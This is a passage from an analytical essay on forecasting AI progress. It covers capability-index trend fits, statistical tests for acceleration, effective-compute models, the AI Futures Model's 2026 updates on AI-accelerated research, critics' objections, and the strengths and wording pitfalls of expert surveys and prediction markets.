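turns a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours. Seventeen weeks of 168 hours come to about 2,900 hours and seventeen 40-hour weeks to only 680, so the figure fits round-the-clock weeks better. Reading it as working weeks would understate the projection by a factor of four, or two doublings.

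The top of the interval is about 11.5 times its bottom, and uncertainty about the slope accounts for nearly all of that spread. Over three years, the gap between 0.45 and 0.67 units a year grows to 0.66 units, and e^(3.69 × 0.66) is about 11. The interval therefore includes almost no allowance for error in the conversion formula at levels no model had reached, or for a change in the trend. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend and that AI's help with research could speed it up. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 was already about seven points above the trend line.

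A confidence interval on a fitted trend gives the range of lines compatible with the data, assuming that one line describes the whole period, past and future, so it doesn't account for how often trends change slope. Ho and colleagues illustrated this by forecasting as if from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The straight line slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst possible date, but a real forecaster can't know whether today is such a date.

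A rough correction is to count how often the trend's slope has changed in the past. METR's time-horizon data span nearly eight years, from 2019 to late 2026. If changes come at random, the chance of another within two years is about 22% if the slope changed once in that period and about 39% if it changed twice. Either chance is high enough that a two-year forecast should include some scenarios with a different slope, even when the fit is excellent.

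In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Ajeya Cotra set a median forecast of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. METR later measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon at roughly one working week, at the top of that range.

### Testing for a change of pace

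To test whether progress has sped up, analysts usually fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change. Analysts can also search for the breakpoint that fits best, but this makes false alarms more likely, because random scatter nearly always looks like a bend somewhere.

Ho and colleagues measured how serious the problem is by running their test on artificial data. When they doubled the pace, the test usually detected the change within two or three months. Noisy scores delayed detection far more than anything else they varied. But when they left the pace unchanged, the test still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

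A false alarm rate of 38% makes a positive result weak evidence. If a forecaster initially sees a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, a positive result raises that chance only to about 40%, even if the test never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study.

On real data, they found a break around April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. This break is much better supported than a typical alarm because it also appears in METR's time horizons, which were measured separately. METR's original report suggested that the doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that this was speculative at first because it depended on only six data points, and that the longer tasks in version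 1.1 later supported it. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves places the change at about the same time.

The exact date of the acceleration is less certain. The first reasoning models came out several months after April 2024, so either something else started it or the test placed the break too early. Too few models set records each year to tell which.

### Anthropic's index since October 2025

A more recent possible sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic's index, AECI. In April 2026 the company released scores that put Claude Mythos Preview far above the previous trend. If the trend broke at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it broke one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose by a factor of 4.28, because one exceptional score then determined almost the whole second slope.

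In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd urged caution about this single result. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on Epoch AI's index. The company might also have used unusually large amounts of computing power, which it couldn't keep increasing at the same rate. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend.

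METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, used data from more models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores for models that Anthropic had not released. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

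METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is more useful to a forecaster than the confidence interval because it allows for errors in the method as well as random scatter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased internal models makes that argument hard to sustain and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had reported earlier. Outsiders therefore can't test the data points that best support a lasting acceleration.

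Outsiders also can't see most of METR's other evidence, which Anthropic said it redacted to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the full version includes many other signs of acceleration, though Cotra, who works at METR, did not see that version. METR's judgement deserves some extra weight because of the hidden evidence, but as expert testimony rather than as data. METR was even less certain how much of the speed-up AI itself caused.

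The ratio falls from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may train less for benchmarks than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is too high even for Anthropic. Under either explanation, 1.4 is the better starting point for a forecast about the whole frontier.

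### A jump or a steeper slope

dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and argued that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller change of slope fits the scores quite well. On this reading, the new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview existed. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, and suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

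These readings differ less in their forecasts than one might expect. If the old trend was 15 points a year, two more years would add:

- 57 points at 1.9 times the old pace
- 49 points at 1.63 times
- 30 points if Mythos was only a jump and the old pace has returned
- 39 to 90 points across the range from 1.3 to 3 that METR would accept

METR's range is far wider than the gap between its main estimate and dprkay's. The internal models are good evidence that the slope changed, which matters more than how much it changed. All these ratios also depend on the index's spacing, which is a convention.

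nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts, responded to METR's findings with a different objection. In ordinary ECI scores, the 2024 break was mainly an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but they show a similar one, of about twofold, in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic's break could be the same gain from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

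This reading fits the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers, and it would make further doublings of the pace less likely. But nostalgebraist describes the data as sparse and noisy, and there are few models on either side of a break at one company. Later models from OpenAI and Google should help forecasters test this reading by fitting each company's trend separately. Those two companies' slopes should stay near their 2024–2025 values if Anthropic was only catching up, and rise if something new is speeding up the whole field.

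## Modelling what drives progress

A fitted trend can't show whether Anthropic's faster pace will last, because that depends on its cause. If the cause was an unusual amount of computing power, the boost may be temporary, as Todd warned. If Anthropic's models now do part of the research, each better model should speed up work on the next. To model causes, forecasters project each input to progress separately and then combine the projections, so they can estimate how a change in one input would affect the trend.

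### Inputs and effective compute

The main inputs are computing power (usually called compute), algorithms, data and research labour. Companies need compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less training. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

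If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a training run of the same size counts as ten times as much effective compute. Cotra notes that Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers". Better data usually counts as a gain in efficiency, and labour matters because researchers find the improvements, though neither data nor labour appears in the formula.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year. Multiplying 4.5 by 2.8 gives effective compute growing roughly 13-fold a year.

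Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index is gaining 15 points a year and rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If growth in training compute fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow less than sixfold a year, and the index would gain about 10 points a year instead of the 15 forecast by extrapolating past scores. The gain would probably be even smaller, because companies would also have less compute for experiments.

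Effective compute has become harder to define since Epoch AI made these estimates. Developers now use compute for reinforcement learning and for long reasoning when the model is run, as well as for pre-training, and a unit of compute adds a different amount of capability in each. The measured gain in efficiency also depends on which test researchers use to judge whether two models are equally capable.

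### Two older models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs in a billion seconds, or 32 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ a second. Another was the computation done over the whole of evolution, which the report put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted several such anchors, projected when someone could afford the training run, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

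In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040. The model's assumption that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years now looks badly wrong. Over six years, doubling every two and a half years gives a fivefold gain, while doubling every eight months gives a 512-fold gain.

Epoch's Direct Approach, published in February 2023, replaced biology with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that the better a model predicts text, the more of its writing a perfect judge must read to tell it from a human's. Human judges need more text than a perfect judge, so the method multiplies that length by a "slowdown factor". If a human judge would need to read more than a scientific paper's worth of text to tell the difference, the method assumes that the AI is as good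 at science as a scientist. Epoch then projected spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when developers could afford such a model.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, and Convergence Analysis found the dates fairly sensitive to it and to the required length of text. Epoch later found inconsistencies in the data behind its scaling law, and correcting them moved the dates earlier. The approach has become outdated mainly because it assumes that capability comes from better text prediction. Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was the weaker model.

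### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 to replace the ones behind its AI 2027 scenario. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old ones, largely because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The model simulates a leading AI company as a loop:

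1. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together give effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is.
2. More capable AI can do more of the coding. The model combines its work with that of human coders into one total.
3. This coding labour and the compute set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, determines how much the company gains from each one. The AI's taste also improves as effective compute grows.
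5. The results make algorithms more efficient, but each further gain takes more work than the last.
6. The company trains a new model with the better algorithms, and the loop starts again.

Until August 2026, the simulation skipped the training in step 6 and applied every improvement immediately. Adding the training delay made the fastest scenarios less likely.

To estimate when each milestone will arrive, the forecasters choose a range for each uncertain parameter. They then run the loop many times with values drawn from those ranges and record when each run reaches milestones such as the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher.

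The forecast date for the Automated Coder originally depended on METR's time horizon, so forecasters had to guess how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace a company's engineers. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the required task length from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. According to the AI Futures Project, the change and a faster estimate of the horizon's growth helped move Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, while Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

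In August the project added two other ways to set this date. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue to a level that seems right for a company with an Automated Coder. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which give

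5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. If the uplift in August was really 1.2, the same sum gives 33 months.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. This agreement only modestly supports the date, since one person's general expectations can easily influence all three sets of guesses.

The later milestones depend mostly on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute. On the model's scale, Lifland's central value for this rate was 2.3 in August and Kokotajlo's was 3. The forecasters then adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but Halstead thought this was overconfident and published 60%. In an earlier version, Lifland's parameters implied a median of five years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, but Lifland's own forecast was two years. The simulation helps forecasters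 make their judgments explicit and consistent with one another, but they still have to rely on those judgments.

### The November 2026 update

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

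Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which added to the original pace of 1 gives about 1.7. Applying the same 80% to the range METR would accept, from 1.3 to 3, gives speed-ups from 1.24 to 2.6.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. In August the project had judged that real-world progress was 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. A 1.7-fold speed-up would instead put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of that scenario.

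Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
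| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point, trusting staff's reports of uplift | December 2027 |
| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | July 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming better software alone can sustain acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

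The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on evidence from the same company over the same year. Any mistake in how Anthropic's staff report their productivity, or in how METR interpreted its index, would shift several rows together. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

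The last row comes from the forecasters' "filtered model". They left its parameter ranges unchanged, discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate, and looked at how the remaining runs continued. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later because the runs that passed had slower growth. The filter keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the original model, so the results depend on the extreme ends of ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. February 2027 is therefore the least reliable date in the table, although it comes from the most detailed method.

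All the forecasters now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would outperform experts at nearly all mental work, will arrive before 2028.

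Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameter values and missing mechanisms as reasons the model had missed, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their calculations suggests that each additional ECI point has recently added more to research productivity than earlier points did. Halstead had listed other weaknesses in August. The data on computing power had not been updated since December, and the project was not tracking research taste as an early sign, although preliminary tests suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on some checkable research decisions. The model may also have been roughly right, with 1.7 being too high.

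### How much faster researchers would have to be

If a company's researchers work twice as fast, its overall progress less than doubles, because training compute still grows at its own rate. Let s be the share of growth in effective compute (measured in logarithms) that comes from better algorithms. For AI to double overall progress through algorithms alone, it must speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1 + 1/s. That factor is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is a half. Cotra uses about this range.

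Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models the pace of software progress as proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research compute stays on trend, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires about 7.4 times as much effective labour. Cotra uses a simpler version with equal exponents and gets 4 to 9 times for the whole range. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

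"Labour" here includes meetings and thinking as well as typing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI help that the company would value as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. According to the post, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing that much help. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

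Measurements of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up in informal Slack polls answered with emoji. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that under every standard economic model he tried, eight times as much code would still imply that researchers' total output had more than doubled. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

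In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may do more low-value work when AI makes it quick, so the value figure is closer to the right input for the model.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a randomised experiment instead of self-reports. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more on such a task, but the study was a pilot with one easily scored task. It also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

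### The critics' case

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that it didn't rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave no additional help.

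Estimates of AI's contribution to the acceleration depend heavily on how much compute researchers had for experiments. If algorithms provide two-thirds of the growth in effective compute and new ideas do not get harder to find, a 1.9-fold pace of progress requires researchers to be 4.7 times as productive with experimental compute on trend, but only 2.7 times as productive with double that amount. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

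AI may still have caused the 2026 acceleration indirectly, if it was the reason for buying the chips. But a forecaster also needs to know whether the effect will compound. Better models can immediately speed up work on the next ones, whereas extra chips depend on factories, power supplies and money. The more of the acceleration that came from chips, the sooner it could run into those limits.

Crediting AI with only half of the 0.9 excess still gives a noticeable speed-up, 1.45 instead of 1.7. The choice of companies matters about as much. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times the old pace when it includes all developers, and crediting AI with 50% to 80% of the 0.4 excess gives a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3.

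Self-reported productivity is an even weaker foundation, because it implies trade-offs that few managers would accept. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up frontier AI. The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. The staff figure assumes that large teams work less efficiently, so that 49 times as many researchers would make research only seven times as fast.

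OpenAI surveyed its staff about such trades. The median answers were 30% for compute and 40% for headcount. Tadepalli converts these into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and a 1.10- to 1.12-fold increase in overall progress. However, the question compared frontier models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. The answers therefore leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and they don't directly measure the speed-up at Anthropic. The true speed-up is probably well above 1.3 and well below 12.

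METR (2026) criticised this kind of evidence in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The AI Futures Model now relies more on reported uplift than in 2025. This protects it from some criticisms of time horizons, such as Naam's finding that the task lengths in AI 2027 were more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's own records. But the change also replaces a measured quantity with one that people mostly estimate.

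Slow experiments could also hold progress back. Greenblatt's formula allows unlimited labour to make up for scarce compute, so sufficiently fast researchers could achieve any pace. In practice, writing the code faster does not shorten a six-week training run. Halstead allows for unknown delays by assuming, with 25% probability, that the step from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes at least six months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding comes from people with unusual access, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

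Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. The company's position is close to METR's. It has said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both organisations looked at the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The 80% figure is best treated as an informed guess with a wide range around it.

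Google DeepMind's recovery gives outsiders a little evidence on whether having stronger internal models is now decisive. Tadepalli argues that if it were, Google's weaker internal models should have left it further behind, but its Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn. Public releases are only a rough guide to what companies use internally, so the recovery is stronger evidence against a runaway lead than against a moderate speed-up.

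Tadepalli also separates the two milestones in the November forecast. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. It doesn't show that an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in law, medicine or management, where the necessary data may be slow to collect. Someone who accepts the 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher can therefore reasonably reject the 35–65% chance for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

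### A worked example of feedback

Suppose a milestone would take three years to reach at the pace of progress before AI gave any significant help. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and that speed-up stays constant, reaching the milestone takes about 21 months (36/1.7).

With feedback, progress speeds up as AI improves. In this example, the path has three parts, each equal to a year of progress at the old pace, and completing each part makes progress 30% faster. The 30% is only an illustration. The table shows how many months each part takes, and also gives results for a starting speed-up of 1.3, the top of the range for all developers.

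| Speed-up in each part | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 months |
| 1.7 throughout | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 21 months |
| 1.7, then 2.2, then 2.9 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 17 months |
| 1.3 throughout | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 28 months |
| 1.3, then 1.7, then 2.2 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 22 months |

A starting speed-up of 1.3 with feedback gives nearly the same date as a constant speed-up of 1.7. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the current speed-up and how it will change, and a single measurement can't show the change. A second assessment by METR using the same methods would help them estimate the change more than a more precise figure for October 2026 would.

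Feedback matters more for distant milestones. If the pace started at 1.7 and rose by 30% after every part, the parts would shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 31 months. Forecasters call this a singularity. A real company would hit limits first, such as a shortage of chips or easy ideas, so the calculation becomes meaningless well before that point.

The three years in this example must be estimated from the pace of progress without AI's help. If a forecaster gets three years by extending a graph of progress in 2026, the graph already includes the help AI gave that year, and dividing by 1.7 would count that help twice.

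## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

The AI Futures Model depends on its builders' guesses about research taste, delays and many other things. Forecasters can instead ask people when a milestone will arrive, or how likely it is by a given year. Who is asked and how the question is worded can each change the answer by decades.

### Surveys of researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that strong opinions about AI would have little influence on who replied. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

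For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance by 2047 that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This figure is now dated, since the respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

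AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in the next round, in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

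Older surveys reached fewer people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a subject few AI researchers then worked on.

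### Panels and tournaments

A panel questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in 2025 with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It sends out new questions roughly every month, and the institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population. LEAP uses the term "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

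Because the panel surveys the same people each time, a change in the results can't come from a change in who answered, apart from dropouts. The panel has twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among returning experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among returning superforecasters, but barely changed among the public.

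In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured persuasion tournament on existential risk with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasons, and could revise their numbers after reading the other side's case. The median AI expert still ended with about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.4% for the median superforecaster. These figures are also dated, but the remaining gap suggests that the groups didn't disagree only because each lacked facts that the other had. If they had, months of discussion should have brought them closer together.

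### Platforms, markets and small groups

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability or a range of dates and change it at any time. The site displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can respond to news within days. But participants are self-selected, and many forecasters on long-running questions haven't updated their numbers for years. The roughly 1,900 people's forecasts on the question about the first general AI system are therefore less informative about current opinion than 1,900 new ones would be.

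Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with money instead of scores. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how prediction markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry within a year. Market prices are most useful for near-term events, because a long contract ties up the trader's money.

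Suppose a trader is sure that an event has a 60% chance of happening by a date eight years away, and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. To this trader, a Yes contract that pays $1 is worth 60/1.05⁸, or about 41 cents, today, and a No contract is worth about 27 cents. If Yes trades between 41 and 73 cents, the trader has no reason to buy either side. The price could therefore be 45 cents even if everyone believed the chance was 60%. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions, and traders can sell early. Manifold, which hosts the market on the adversarial Turing test, uses play money, so its traders give up no interest but also have less reason to correct a wrong price.

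Small groups of forecasters can revise their estimates quickly and explain exactly why. Two such groups are Sentinel, which watches for signs of global catastrophes, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts by a few named people. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland had cut his to 4.5, partly because of results from three new models. Readers can check these reasons, which they can't do with a survey median. However, people who work together tend to share assumptions, so five forecasts from one group contain much less information than five from strangers.

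### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys give the clearest evidence that wording matters. Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
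|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is so much later, but they suggest several reasons. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led respondents to give later dates. They may also have associated occupations with physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Finally, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

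Researchers could test the first explanation by asking the occupations question without the lead-in. Until someone does, averaging 2047 and 2116 would be a mistake, because the result would not be a forecast for either question. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so researchers' expectations clearly shifted, whichever wording is better.

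For medium-term forecasts, the early part of the distribution matters more than the median. In 2023 the respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027 and a 10% chance of them doing all occupations by 2037. This ten-year gap is much smaller than the 69 years between the medians, but it is still large enough to change what a government would do.

The surveys also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. For the all-tasks milestone, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away (about 2040) when respondents named years and 34 years away (about 2057) when they gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so it is safest to use both and report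 both results. If only one is possible, asking for probabilities at fixed years suits the medium term better, because it can give the chance by 2032, for example, without a fitted curve.

LEAP has had a different problem with wording. One question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched each of several scenarios. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the two are different, and the institute corrected its report. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will, but only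 this second expert thinks a majority for "rapid" is possible.

### Who answers

Who is surveyed can affect the results as much as how the questions are worded. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in an open survey about how AI would progress in 2025, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts date for a similar milestone. Part of the gap comes from an extra year or so of progress and from the restriction to cognitive tasks. But people who choose to answer a forecasting survey presumably also take fast progress more seriously than the average published researcher.

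A random sample avoids this problem only if enough of the people invited reply. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and believe theirs is the largest survey of its kind. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that the response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. AI Impacts has an interest in that comparison, but it is right that a high response rate can matter more than a large sample.

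Some of the remaining bias can be measured. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply in 2023, and they expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised concerns about the survey's questions on extinction and its links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of extinction risk was also the same, 5%, among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't drive the result, but it doesn't show that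 people who have hardly thought about the risk can estimate it.

### Pooling the answers

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a milestone happening by 2030 at 5%, 20% and 60%. There are three common ways to combine their answers.

The **mean** is (5 + 20 + 60)/3, or 28.3%.

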